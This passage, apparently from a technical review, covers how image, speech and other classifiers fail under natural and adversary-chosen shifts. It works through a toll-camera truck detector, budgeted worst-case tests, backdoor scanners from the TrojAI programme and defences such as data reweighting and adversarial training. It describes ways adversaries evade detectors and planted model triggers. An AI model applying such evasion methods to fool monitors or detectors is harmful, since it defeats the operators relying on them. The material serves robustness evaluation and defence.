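| Original | 97.7% | 77.4% | 91.7% |
| Generated from a caption | 91.1% | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| Worst of several colours | 83.4% | 59.1% | 80.6% |
| Worst of several textures | 81.6% | 58.9% | 80.1% |
| Optimised against ResNet-50 | 21.6% | 32.9% | 64.2% |

The optimised backgrounds lowered the standard classifiers' accuracy by 76 points, compared with 7 for backgrounds that followed a caption. ResNet-50, the network used in the optimisation, fell to 2.0%, but the other six classifiers averaged 24.9%, so most of the effect transferred to them. EVA-CLIP, a later version of CLIP with more stable large-scale training, was much more robust than the others, but optimised backgrounds still lowered its accuracy by more than three times as much as caption-based ones.

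These are upper estimates for anyone working with physical objects, because the optimisation could use any detail the generator could draw. Some of the effect may also come from computed patterns like the one on Weckert's shirt rather than from cues in the training data. Someone who uploads an edited picture could use such a background directly, but a driver couldn't.

### The case for natural tests

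Many researchers prefer natural tests because the main alternative, testing on artificially altered pictures, has predicted performance on real data poorly. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They called a shift natural if the pictures were unmodified and synthetic if someone had altered them, for example with noise, simulated fog or computed perturbations.

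A more accurate model usually does better on every test, which makes robustness hard to compare. One model might fall from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but the first loses less. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve through the ordinary models, giving the accuracy β to expect on the shifted test for each accuracy on the standard test. They defined a model's effective robustness as

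ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are its accuracies on the standard and shifted tests.

Robustness to synthetic changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Most robustness techniques left models on or near the curve for natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several of these shifts, and the gains were small. The best model on new collections of photographs was about two points above the curve, and one model trained on 300 million pictures was slightly below it.

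Training against computed perturbations helped on two video tests, with average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But it lowered ordinary accuracy, and the ResNet-50s trained this way were 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the shifted tests than the same network without such training.

This is good evidence against relying on artificial perturbations alone, but weaker evidence for relying on averages. If a driver parks in a field, a photograph of the car there is still unmodified, so a collection of such photographs would be a natural test by Taori and colleagues' definition, even if an adversary had selected every one. Their video tests already combine natural pictures with selection, because they score a model on the frame it handles worst among about 20 neighbouring frames.

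They also included a set of photographs that other researchers had selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, but accuracy rose quickly among stronger models. A worst-case test collected against one model can therefore be an ordinary hard test for a stronger one.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticise artificial tests for a different reason in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. In the work they criticise, which includes more than fifty papers on defences, an attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real system that someone would have to attack this way and couldn't find a convincing one. A common example was a stop sign subtly altered to mislead a self-driving car, but someone who wants the car to miss the sign can knock it over, which works every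 time and needs no knowledge of machine learning. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid a traffic camera can buy a spray intended to make his number plate unreadable.

They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will get his input wrong anyway. Its success rate is the model's ordinary test error. Several defences against small perturbations had raised that error, which made this attack more likely to work. An operator who ignores average risk can therefore become easier to attack.

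But their argument doesn't support using averages in every case. They took a digit classifier that had withstood many attempts to fool it with small changes, and altered only the unimportant pixels around each digit, which made it get every picture wrong. In another test they drew a random line across the digit, and the median number of attempts before an error was six. Real attackers choose their own starting point and make changes as large as they like, so the set S(B) is often wider than the artificial tests assume.

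Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with part of it in a separate passage. He argues that the total number of errors matters less for security than whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. He thinks a designer should estimate how often an adversary will be present, since "never" is usually too optimistic and "always" too pessimistic. In one comparison, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if a particular kind of attack made up at least 7.1% of cases. For the choice between the two truck detectors above, the equivalent threshold is 6.25%.

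### Random noise and the nearest error

A test of average performance can sometimes predict the worst case directly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) show this for random noise, starting with a linear model, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

Take a picture that the model classifies correctly, and let d be the distance from it to the nearest error. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the picture. For a linear model, the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. This part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whatever the size of the picture. The model errs when it exceeds d, which happens with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives

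d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the distance d to the nearest error is 0.23. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy picture. An adversary can cause an error with such a small change because it moves only in the direction that matters, whereas random noise is spread over thousands of others.

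Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several of them. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network erred 1% of the time, and then searched for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicted. A network trained against computed perturbations deviated most, with errors somewhat farther away than predicted.

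Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that doesn't assume a flat boundary. If a model errs on a share μ of noisy versions of a picture, where μ is below one half, then at least half of those noisy versions are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. So if a model has a noticeable error rate in noise, some of its errors must be close to these noisy versions. They suggest testing new defences on noise, and a set of earlier defences that later attacks had broken also failed this test.

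Accuracy on noisy images is usually a good proxy for robustness to small pixel changes, but it has exceptions and doesn't cover every kind of change. One digit classifier became more robust to small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise. Training against perturbations also made a network much worse at handling low contrast, with 55% accuracy at the most severe level compared with 85% for an ordinary network.

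Natural variation is a particularly poor proxy for an adversary moving a spurious cue. In the linear truck model from the first section, trucks on roads have an average cue reading of +1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Random variation would push the reading down to −1, the average for photographs without trucks, in only about one in 32,000 photographs, and the detector misses just 1.3% of trucks on roads. A driver who parks in a suitable field gets a reading of about −1 every time, and the detector then misses 91% of trucks. An operator could work out from natural variation how far the reading has to fall, but not how easily a driver can lower it.

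### When a natural test is informative enough

The average miss rate on a natural test can be a good estimate when exploiting the cue costs an adversary more than it saves. Suppose that leaving the road costs a haulier €30 in time and fuel, and that the detector misses 2% of trucks on the road and 60% off it. Leaving the road lowers his chance of paying the charge by 58 percentage points, so it saves him money only if the charge is above about €52. If the charge is €20, few drivers will leave the road, and the natural test's 4.9% is a reasonable forecast of the miss rate. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about malware, that an imperfect detector can still be useful if it relies on features that are expensive for the attacker to change.

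The share of inputs that come from adversaries also matters. If 1% of drivers always leave the road, the overall error rate rises only from 4.9% to about 5.5%, which a toll operator can probably tolerate. An army looking for enemy trucks can't assume the increase will be so small, because every truck it wants to find belongs to an adversary.

The operator also benefits when the adversary has few attempts and poor feedback. In the example with 20 settings, an adversary who knows nothing about the model and has one attempt succeeds 10% of the time, which equals the average. If he can see each result and try a new setting, he succeeds within three attempts 27% of the time and within seven attempts 52% of the time. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban someone after one forbidden upload. That would keep his success rate near the average, unless he can open more accounts.

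For an adversary like this, the share of settings that fail is more informative than whether any failure exists. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, compare two inputs that each have some error nearby. The model is right on 99% of the inputs near the first but only 1% of those near the second. A worst-case test gives both the same result, but someone who changes the first input at random will rarely cause an error. The rarity of errors offers much less protection against a better search. In the robot game described earlier, a blocker that moved at random won less than 1% of episodes, while a trained one won 86%.

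Lack of feedback protects the operator only if the adversary can't guess the cue. A driver who has noticed that trucks are normally on roads can choose the field first instead of trying 20 settings. He then has a 60% chance of escaping, even if he never learns whether the detector saw him.

An average over natural shifts is least useful when the cue is easy to change and an adversary can try many times and reuse whatever works. Someone who wants a good score from a language model judge can test hundreds of rewordings of the same text on a copy of the model and submit only the best one. For such a system, the operator has to say which changes the test allowed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends stating the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without them a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to disprove. In the truck example, someone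 can check a claim of "4.9% error on photographs from another region", but can't check "robust to changes of background" until the operator says who picks the background and from how many.

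## Testing a model against shifts an adversary would choose

Suppose a toll operator wants to know how many trucks its roadside detector would miss if hauliers tried to avoid the charge. The operator first lists the spurious cues that a haulier could change while still driving the same truck. It can find candidates by using training-data statistics, surrogate models or language models, or by asking an experienced driver.

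The operator records who controls each cue and what changing it costs. In this example, covering the company name on the side of the truck costs €5 per trip, waiting until no other truck is in view costs €15, and leaving the road costs €30. Hauliers don't control the camera's height, so the operator keeps it fixed.

### Changing one cue at a time

The operator can then measure each cue's effect with paired photographs of the same truck, with and without the cue. Editing existing photographs is quicker, but the edits may not have the same effect as real changes. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) checked this on medical images. Simulated changes of scanner correctly predicted whether performance on real images would rise or fall for every model and shift tested. Simulated changes in patients' recorded sex did so in 83% of cases. Predicting only the direction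 of change is a fairly weak test, since guessing would be right about half the time and a correct prediction can still be far off in size.

An operator who can't alter a cue may be able to reweight the test data instead. Suppose the test set has 200 photographs with trucks, 160 of them on roads, and 200 without trucks, 40 of which show a road. If each photograph that fits the usual pattern counts as a quarter of a photograph and each exception counts as four, roads become associated with the absence of trucks, while the weighted totals for trucks and roads stay the same. *PhysioTRACE* (2026), a stress test for models of physiological signals, compares performance with the link between cue and label intact, removed and reversed. It then subtracts the drop that a control classifier shows on the same records, because the exceptions may be harder to classify. Reweighting fails if the test set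 has no exceptions and gives noisy results if it has only a few.

### Combinations, budgets and a reversed ranking

The table gives invented results for two detectors, A and B, under every combination of the haulier's three changes. It also shows how often each combination occurs in an ordinary test set.

| Changes | Cost per trip | Share of natural test | A misses | B misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
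| None | €0 | 80% | 2% | 5% |
| Name covered | €5 | 5% | 25% | 8% |
| No other truck in view | €15 | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| Name covered, no other truck | €20 | 1% | 30% | 10% |
| Off the road | €30 | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Off the road, name covered | €35 | 1% | 35% | 30% |
| Off the road, no other truck | €45 | 1% | 12% | 25% |
| All three | €50 | 0% | 40% | 70% |

On the natural test, A misses 4.1% of trucks and B misses 6.1%, so the operator would choose A. A budgeted test instead takes the highest miss rate among the combinations a haulier can afford.

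| Budget per trip | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 2% | 5% |
| €5 | 25% | 8% |
| €20 | 30% | 10% |
| €35 | 35% | 30% |
| €50 | 40% | 70% |

B is now better at budgets from €5 up to €50, where A becomes better again. An operator who tested only one budget would see at most one of these reversals, so the result should be reported as a curve across budgets.

The size of the charge determines which part of the curve matters. At €40, covering the name costs a haulier €5 and raises the chance of getting past A by 23 percentage points, which is worth €9.20. Against B, no change gains more than it costs, so B still misses only 5%. At €80, making all three changes against B gains €52 and costs €50, and B then misses 70% of the trucks whose drivers do this. Against A, the best choice is still to cover the name, and A misses 25%.

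Testing each cue separately would not reveal B's main weakness. The three changes raise its miss rate by 3, 1 and 15 points when made separately, but by 65 points when made together. An operator can try all eight combinations of three cues, but 13 cues that are either present or absent have 8,192 combinations.

Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, wrote programs that draw scenes from 13 to 69 adjustable settings, such as layout, lighting and pose, and searched automatically for the settings that caused a model's largest errors. The programs kept important objects visible enough to identify, because otherwise the worst case would be a picture that nobody could judge. Even after 150 million queries, they could not tell whether a search had reached the true worst case, so they make claims only about the worst case they found.

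A tester who stops searching too soon can also rank models wrongly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 image models against computed pixel noise. They fixed the permitted amount of noise and varied only the length of the search for it. One model, ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its correct answers after a 10-step search but only 8.4% after 200 steps, while another lost just 2 points. The longer search took 19 times as much computing, so a tester might run it on only some of the models. Seventeen of the 42 lost at least 20 points in the longer search. Choosing 11 models by their short-search scores would have identified five of these, hardly better than choosing at random. A tester who instead chose models that ten steps damaged much more than one step would have identified 11.

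Error curves for real classifiers also cross as the noise grows. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert compared four kinds of robust training on small photographs in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020). Ordinary adversarial training gave the lowest error of the four (38%) when noise could change each colour value by at most 1 level out of 255, but the highest (92%) when the limit was 8 levels. Of 22 recent robustness papers they checked, 12 reported results for only one noise level, although *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already used curves to compare 16 defended models.

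### Finding the worst shift in existing records

Some shifts change how often a cue appears without creating any new kind of input. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes how to find the worst shift of this kind from data the operator already has. The main example is a model that predicts whether a patient has a disease, using the result of a laboratory test if a doctor ordered one. Doctors order more tests for sick patients, so the order itself is a spurious cue.

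In a simple example, half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. Test results average 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The model predicts "sick" for patients with a result above −1 and "healthy" for everyone else, including those without a test. It is right 75% of the time.

The tester first names the conditional distribution that may change, which here is the probability of a test given the patient's true condition. The share of sick patients and the meaning of a test result stay fixed. If Y is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, the shifted distribution is

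log-odds of a test = −1 + 2Y + δ₀ + δ₁Y.

The number δ₀ raises or lowers the rate of testing for everyone, and δ₁ changes that rate further for the sick. A bound such as δ₀² + δ₁² ≤ λ² limits the size of the shift.

To estimate the model's error after a shift, the tester gives each existing record a weight equal to its new probability divided by its old one. With δ₀ = −1.05 and δ₁ = 0, for example, doctors test 49% of the sick instead of 73%. Each sick patient with a test then counts as 0.67 of a patient, and each sick patient without one counts as 1.91. The weighted average of the recorded errors estimates the new error rate, so the tester doesn't have to run the model again. But large shifts can give a few records very large weights, which makes the estimate noisy. Finding the δ with the highest weighted error is also a hard optimisation problem in general.

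Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the error near the original data by a quadratic,

error(δ) ≈ error(0) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ,

where δ is the list of all the shift parameters, g is the slope and H is the curvature. Both come from covariances in the existing records. When only δ₀ changes, g is the average covariance between making an error and having had a test, among patients with the same true condition. In the simple version this gives

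error ≈ 0.252 − 0.024δ₀ + 0.037δ₀².

At δ₀ = −1.05, the formula gives an error of 31.8%, close to the exact 31.2%. At δ₀ = −4, when doctors test almost nobody, it gives 94%, while the exact figure is 48%, so the approximation is safe only for fairly small shifts. The approximation is useful because a computer can quickly find the largest value of a quadratic within the bound, even with dozens of parameters.

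The tester then shows the worst shift to experts, who may ask for tighter limits. With no limits, the worst case in the laboratory example is that doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which lowers accuracy to 16%. If δ₁ must stay between −1 and 1, the worst case is that doctors test nobody, and accuracy is 50%. If testing changes in the same way for everyone and falls by at most 20 percentage points overall, the worst-case accuracy is 69%.

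Thams and colleagues reject the first of these shifts as unrealistic, which is reasonable if nobody gains from it. But a clinic that earns a fee for each diagnosis could order tests for all its healthy patients without falsifying any results. The model would then classify 69% of them as sick, instead of 19%. When an adversary chooses the shift, the limits should depend on how difficult or expensive each change is to make, not on how often it happens naturally. The method can handle this because its bound can allow larger changes in some parameters than in others. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) instead limits the overall distance between the old and new data. This is easier to set up, but it represents the adversary's limits only if distance reflects how difficult or expensive the changes are.

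Thams and colleagues also tested a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces. They used 31 parameters to shift how often attributes such as baldness, lipstick and glasses appear in different groups. At λ = 2, the worst shift they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. They compared a typical shift found this way with 400 random shifts of the same size, none of which lowered accuracy as much. The typical shift made baldness more common among older women, from 4.7% to 10.9%, and lipstick less common among young women, from 92.4% to 86.8%. A tester can use such a list to consider who could cause those changes.

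Accuracy fell further as the bound grew, to 81.2% at λ = 4, 73.6% at 6, 68.1% at 8 and 64.8% at 10. The worst case can be even lower. At λ = 10, a search that used the weighted error directly found a shift with a true accuracy of 59.6%. The estimated accuracy for that shift was only 13.0%, because the search selected the most extreme of many noisy estimates. An operator who picks the worst of many combinations should therefore remeasure the model's accuracy on that combination with new data.

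### Shortcuts and domain shift in voice-spoofing detectors

A model can also do worse after a change that makes the task harder for any model. An operator needs to know whether this happened or the model relied on a spurious cue, because removing a cue won't help if the task itself became harder. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) separates the two problems in detectors of synthetic speech. In a widely used training set, real and fake recordings differ in how much silence surrounds the speech. That difference comes from how people produced the recordings, and anyone can change the amount of silence with an audio editor.

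Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of silence or noise to the beginning or end of recordings, which does not alter any traces of synthesis in the speech. They measured an error score that combines missed fakes and rejected real voices. For a detector with standard training, noise before the fakes raised this score 67-fold, from 0.004 to about 0.27. The score for another detector, whose training included recordings with the silence trimmed, rose from 0.203 to about 0.29.

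Telephone compression affected the two detectors much more evenly. The GSM codec raised the cost by 81% for the standard detector and by 68% for the other. Rubio and colleagues interpret this even effect as the sign of an ordinary domain shift, and the very uneven effect of padding as the sign of a shortcut.

The shortcut is probably real, but the factor of 67 may exaggerate the effect of padding. The detectors receive only about four seconds of audio, so if the researchers kept the first four seconds of each padded recording, almost no speech remained. Noise at the end avoids this problem, and it still raised the standard detector's cost by a factor of 45.

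The fix also made the cost on unaltered recordings about 50 times higher, and on padded fakes the two detectors were nearly equal. An operator who looked only at the relative increase would choose the second detector, although the first was better or about as good in both conditions. Trimming may not explain all of the extra cost, because the second detector's training also added echoes, background noise and compression. A third detector was trained on more data without trimming. Its cost rose about 20-fold on padded fakes, from 0.006 to 0.12, so it still used the shortcut, but it did better on them than either of the others.

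### Weaknesses in models nobody tampered with

Backdoor scanners look for signs that somebody has planted a trigger in a model, but they sometimes flag models that nobody has tampered with. Several teams built such scanners for TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), examines clean models that at least half the teams' scanners misclassified. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds of testing.

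The analysts suspected that some of these models had natural vulnerabilities, meaning cues that work like a planted trigger. The misjudged models had often received stronger adversarial training or, in some rounds, shared a training dataset. But the analysts did not establish that the models had such vulnerabilities, and the scanners may have erred only because they had little exposure to models of that kind.

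Reese and colleagues also computed small patches for traffic signs, similar in form to the planted triggers. Apart from patches related to a planted trigger, none fooled a model more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked nearly every time. The researchers conclude that planted triggers are a different class of attack. That distinction matters for finding a saboteur, but a patch that works even half the time could be very useful to someone who wants to mislead the model.

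For spurious cues, the TrojAI report gives the example of a classifier that has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. An army could build a soccer field on a base so that the classifier labels it a school. To find such weaknesses, the analysts compare error rates for photographs of the same class that differ in one attribute:

z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)).

Here p and p′ are the error rates in the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of photographs, and p* is the groups' combined error rate. The true class stays fixed, so a large z suggests that the attribute affects the model's errors.

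The analysts tried this on a classifier of satellite images that was 67% accurate. For military facilities, one of the largest scores was −14.3, for photographs taken between 8:00 and 9:00 compared with all others. It is hard to estimate risk from this score. A large score can reflect a small effect in a large dataset. An error gap of five percentage points gives a z-score of about 0.7 with 100 photographs in each group and about 7 with 10,000. This was also the most extreme score among 288 time windows, and photographs taken at different hours may show different regions. A base commander also can't choose when a satellite passes overhead. He could build a soccer field, but the analysts didn't test the effect of doing so.

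An audit that looks only for tampering can reject a clean model and pass one that an adversary can easily mislead. A scanner's alarm is a reason to investigate by finding a cue and measuring how often changing it causes an error. A buyer who wants to know if an army can hide a base from the model needs that error rate even if nobody planted the cue. The TrojAI report's experiments on language models measured only planted triggers, so the report offers little help with natural vulnerabilities in those models.

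### Missing cues and later adversaries

A budgeted test covers only the changes someone thought to include. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst case will look too good if the list leaves out important real changes. In the toll example, detector B might miss 90% of trucks with their headlights on, and neither table would show it. Two teams can estimate how much they have overlooked by listing cues independently. Suppose one team finds 12 cues, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's cues, so its 10 are probably about half of all the cues, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because both teams tend to overlook the same obscure cues.

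The costs in the test can also change after release. If someone starts selling a €10 kit that makes all three changes to a truck's appearance and surroundings, perhaps with an app that finds quiet places to park, B's miss rate at that budget rises from 8% to 70%, even though B has not changed. The cyclic attack in Go similarly became easier once people could copy it. An operator can rerun the search whenever prices change or a new trick appears, but may learn of the trick only after many hauliers have used it. Talluri (2026) notes in *AUTO-ART* that no academic laboratory runs long-term field studies of how attacks change after deployment on a large scale, so there is little evidence on how quickly such a test goes out of date.

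## Ways to take the cue away from the adversary

Once a test shows that hauliers can fool a detector by covering the company name, the operator can change the model, the evidence it receives or what hauliers can learn about it. Adversaries can counter each of these defences, so the operator has to consider how much effort or money that would take.

| Defence | What it changes | What it costs | How an adversary answers |
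|---|---|---|---|
| Break the correlation in the training data | Which features predict the label | New or edited data, sometimes accuracy | Moves a cue that nobody edited |
| Keep only relations that hold across environments | Which features the model relies on | Data from several environments | Changes something that never varied in them |
| Train on adversarial inputs | The response to known attacks | Computing and ordinary accuracy | Makes a different kind of change |
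| Add a sensor | How much evidence comes from the object itself | Equipment at every site | Fools or avoids the sensor |
| Hide or randomise the rule | What the adversary knows | Unequal treatment, legal trouble | Pools observations, or satisfies every possible rule |
| Limit attempts | How fast the adversary learns | Delays for honest users | Opens more accounts or shares results |
| Retrain after each trick | How long a trick works | Repeated labelling and training | Finds another trick |

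### Breaking the correlation in the training data

An operator can edit the training photographs, for instance by pasting each truck onto random backgrounds, so that roads no longer predict trucks. More photographs from the same source won't help, because roads predict trucks in those too. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) makes the same point about language models that learn from people's choices between two answers. It proposes adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the cue, and picking the winner of each pair at random.

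Weakening the correlation may be enough, without removing it entirely. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents learned to run needless searches on maths problems when a cue in the prompt matched the type of task in at least 80% of training examples. At 70% the effect largely vanished. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) similarly found that methods for removing shortcuts helped little until the correlation was strong. These thresholds won't hold for every cue. Models learned some of the planted patterns described earlier from very few training images, but those patterns always matched the label.

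Photographs usually contain several cues, and removing only some of them can help an adversary. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) derives a simple rule for a linear model. The model is right if the strengths of the object's own features and of the cues that point to the right answer add up to more than the strengths of the cues that point to the wrong one. Any cue that the operator has fully randomised in training drops out of the comparison.

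Suppose the truck's own features have a strength of 7, the company name 8 and the road 6. A truck on the road with its name covered scores 7 + 6 − 8 = 5, so the detector finds it. To escape, a haulier has to cover the name and also leave the road, which gives 7 − 8 − 6 = −7. If the operator randomises only the backgrounds, the road no longer affects the score and covering the name is enough, because 7 − 8 = −1. The worst score has improved from −7 to −1, but at the prices in the previous section, the cost of escaping has fallen from €35 to €5. If the operator had randomised the name instead, the worst score would have been 7 − 6 = 1, and the detector would have found every truck. The operator therefore doesn't have to randomise every cue, provided the truck's own features outweigh the remaining cues combined.

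Alavi saw the same pattern in composite photographs of birds, in which both the background and a watermark predicted the type of bird. Training with random backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst combination of cues from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising both cues raised accuracy on the worst combination to 98.2%. In another test, randomising four of eight artificial cues lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

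The edits also have to be correct. When 5% of them swapped the bird but kept the old label, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 93.4% to 63.4% in the model trained with random backgrounds only. Edits made by an image generator rarely damaged the bird, but they often left the type of background unchanged. Of those that passed an automatic check, only 14% to 43% changed it.

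### Relations that hold across environments

An operator has to know about a cue to randomise it. Invariance-based methods try to avoid this requirement by comparing training data from several environments, such as different regions or cameras, and favouring relations that are the same in all of them. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) studies what happens when deployment involves a kind of shift that none of those environments contained.

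Their linear setting is

x = a + η,

y = β*·x + ξ.

Here x is a list of readings and y is the quantity to predict. The shift a differs between environments. The true coefficients β* stay the same everywhere, and so do the distributions of the noise terms η and ξ. A hidden common cause can make η and ξ correlated, and then ordinary regression gives a spurious cue the wrong coefficient. If a model uses the coefficients β, a shift adds (β* − β)·a to its error. A shift therefore adds no error in a direction where the model's coefficients are right, but in other directions its contribution to the squared error grows with the square of its size.

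Comparing environments identifies β* only in the directions in which a varied. Suppose a model estimates a truck's load from the height of its body above the road and the size of its company logo. Large firms have big logos and heavy loads, so giving the logo a coefficient of 0.8 lowers the mean squared error from 1 to 0.36. The training sites had cameras at different heights, which shifted the height reading, but logos varied in the same way at every site. If the two readings are otherwise unrelated, an invariance method keeps the 0.8, as ordinary regression does, because the data contain no evidence against it. A haulier who shrinks his logo by two standard deviations raises the error to 0.36 + (0.8 × 2)² = 2.92. A model that ignored logos would still have an error of 1.

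The operator can't always tell which neglected readings matter. Kostin and colleagues therefore look for the model with the lowest error under the least favourable β* that fits the training data. When shifts in new directions are large, this model gives those directions no weight. Its worst-case error still grows with the shift, since y may really depend on the readings it ignores, but it grows more slowly than with ordinary regression or anchor regression, a leading invariance method.

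They also tested the methods on measurements of gene activity in single cells. In each of 28 problems, the models predicted one gene's activity from that of three others. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells that had one of the three predictor genes knocked out. When the test cells had the same gene knocked out, anchor regression and a related method did best. Once a third of the test cells had a different gene knocked out, both did worse than ordinary regression. The model designed for unseen directions did better than either, and its lead grew with the share of unseen knockouts. The theory covers only linear models with added shifts, and nobody chose the knockouts to mislead a model, so an adversary could do more damage than this test shows.

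An adversary has good reason to look for unseen directions, because the operator has already corrected the model for the changes in its training environments and has probably tested it on them too. Anyone with access to the training data can list what never varied, such as logos or headlights, and try the easiest item first. The operator can use the same list. Kostin and colleagues suggest that their calculation could help researchers choose which experiment to run next, and an operator could use it to choose which kind of site to photograph.

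### Training on adversarial inputs

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training often increases a model's reliance on spurious cues. In the usual form of this training, an algorithm finds a small change to each training picture that greatly increases the model's error, and the model learns from the altered picture. Several researchers had blamed spurious cues for models' weakness to small pixel changes, so one might expect the training to reduce reliance on them.

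They start with linear regression, in which the outcome depends only on core features but spurious features are correlated with those. An attacker may change the input by at most ε. They prove that adversarial training then minimises

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

where σ² is the ordinary mean squared error, θ is the list of the model's weights, c₁ is about 0.80 and c₂ about 0.36. The term ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights, and its exact form depends on how the experimenter limits the attacker. The model therefore gains from any change that shrinks ‖θ‖ without adding much ordinary error, and spreading the weight over spurious features can do that.

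Suppose a core reading and a cue are about equally informative. One model puts a weight of 1 on the core reading, and another puts 0.5 on each. An attacker can change the readings by at most ε in total. If that total is the square root of the summed squared changes (the ℓ₂ norm), the attacker can move the first model's score by ε but the second's by only 0.71ε, because the allowed change has to be divided between two readings. If it is the sum of the sizes of the changes (the ℓ₁ norm), the first score can still move by ε, but the second by only 0.5ε. Adversarial training under either limit therefore favours the model that uses the cue.

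If the limit instead applies to each reading separately (ℓ∞), the attacker can change both readings by ε at once. Both scores then move by ε, and the cue offers no protection unless it varies on a larger scale than the core reading. If its scale is twice as large, the cue needs only half the weight, and the mixed score moves by (0.5 + 0.25)ε = 0.75ε. Consistent with this, Moayeri and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training raised reliance on spurious features in their linear model only when those features had a larger scale than the core ones.

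They then tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers, covering two network sizes, the ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ limits, and five attack budgets for each limit. On ImageNet-9, switching from same-class to random backgrounds reduced accuracy more for nine of the ten ℓ₂ networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks than for a standard network. The larger network with the highest ℓ₂ budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard one. On birds with land or water backgrounds, all ten ℓ₂ networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds than a standard network.

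Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, which could have produced some of these gaps. At the highest ℓ₂ budget, the larger network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.8% to 56.1%. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided each network's accuracy on two harder tests by its accuracy on ImageNet. On pictures with added noise or blur, which damage the object and background alike, the ratio was about the same for all networks. On photographs of household objects in unusual rooms and positions, the ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. This supports their explanation, but those photographs also change the viewpoint, so backgrounds may account for only part of the loss.

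In another experiment, they tinted small pictures red or green according to class and trained ordinary networks on them. The more closely the tint matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under pixel attack, as long as the test pictures kept the tint. An operator who tests only with small pixel changes could therefore mistake reliance on a cue for robustness.

In January 2026, Wang, Pan and Wang returned to the question in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, using a model with two features. They varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the label and how separable each feature was, meaning the distance between its values for the two classes relative to their spread. To keep the mathematics manageable, they trained one classifier on clean data, used it to compute perturbations and trained another on the perturbed data. They then measured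 the change in accuracy on a test set in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

Their results mostly agree with the 2022 work. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was more separable, both ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ perturbations could lower accuracy on the new test set. But ℓ∞ perturbations could raise it when the correlation was moderate, or when the core feature was more separable, even if the correlation was strong. This is a possible explanation for why Moayeri and colleagues saw reliance fall in some wide networks trained with ℓ∞ perturbations, which their own theory couldn't explain. It remains unconfirmed because the newer experiments used linear classifiers on artificial data, and nobody has a good way to measure separability in real photographs.

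The truck detector in the first section is in the unfavourable region. By the 2026 measure, the road is four times as separable as the truck, and in training the road always agrees with the label. Training against small pixel changes would be a poor defence against drivers who park in fields. The operator would do better to train on changes a driver can make, such as covered names and unusual parking places. Even that protects only against changes similar to those in the training data, as shown by the Go programs that lost again after retraining.

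### A sensor that is expensive to fool

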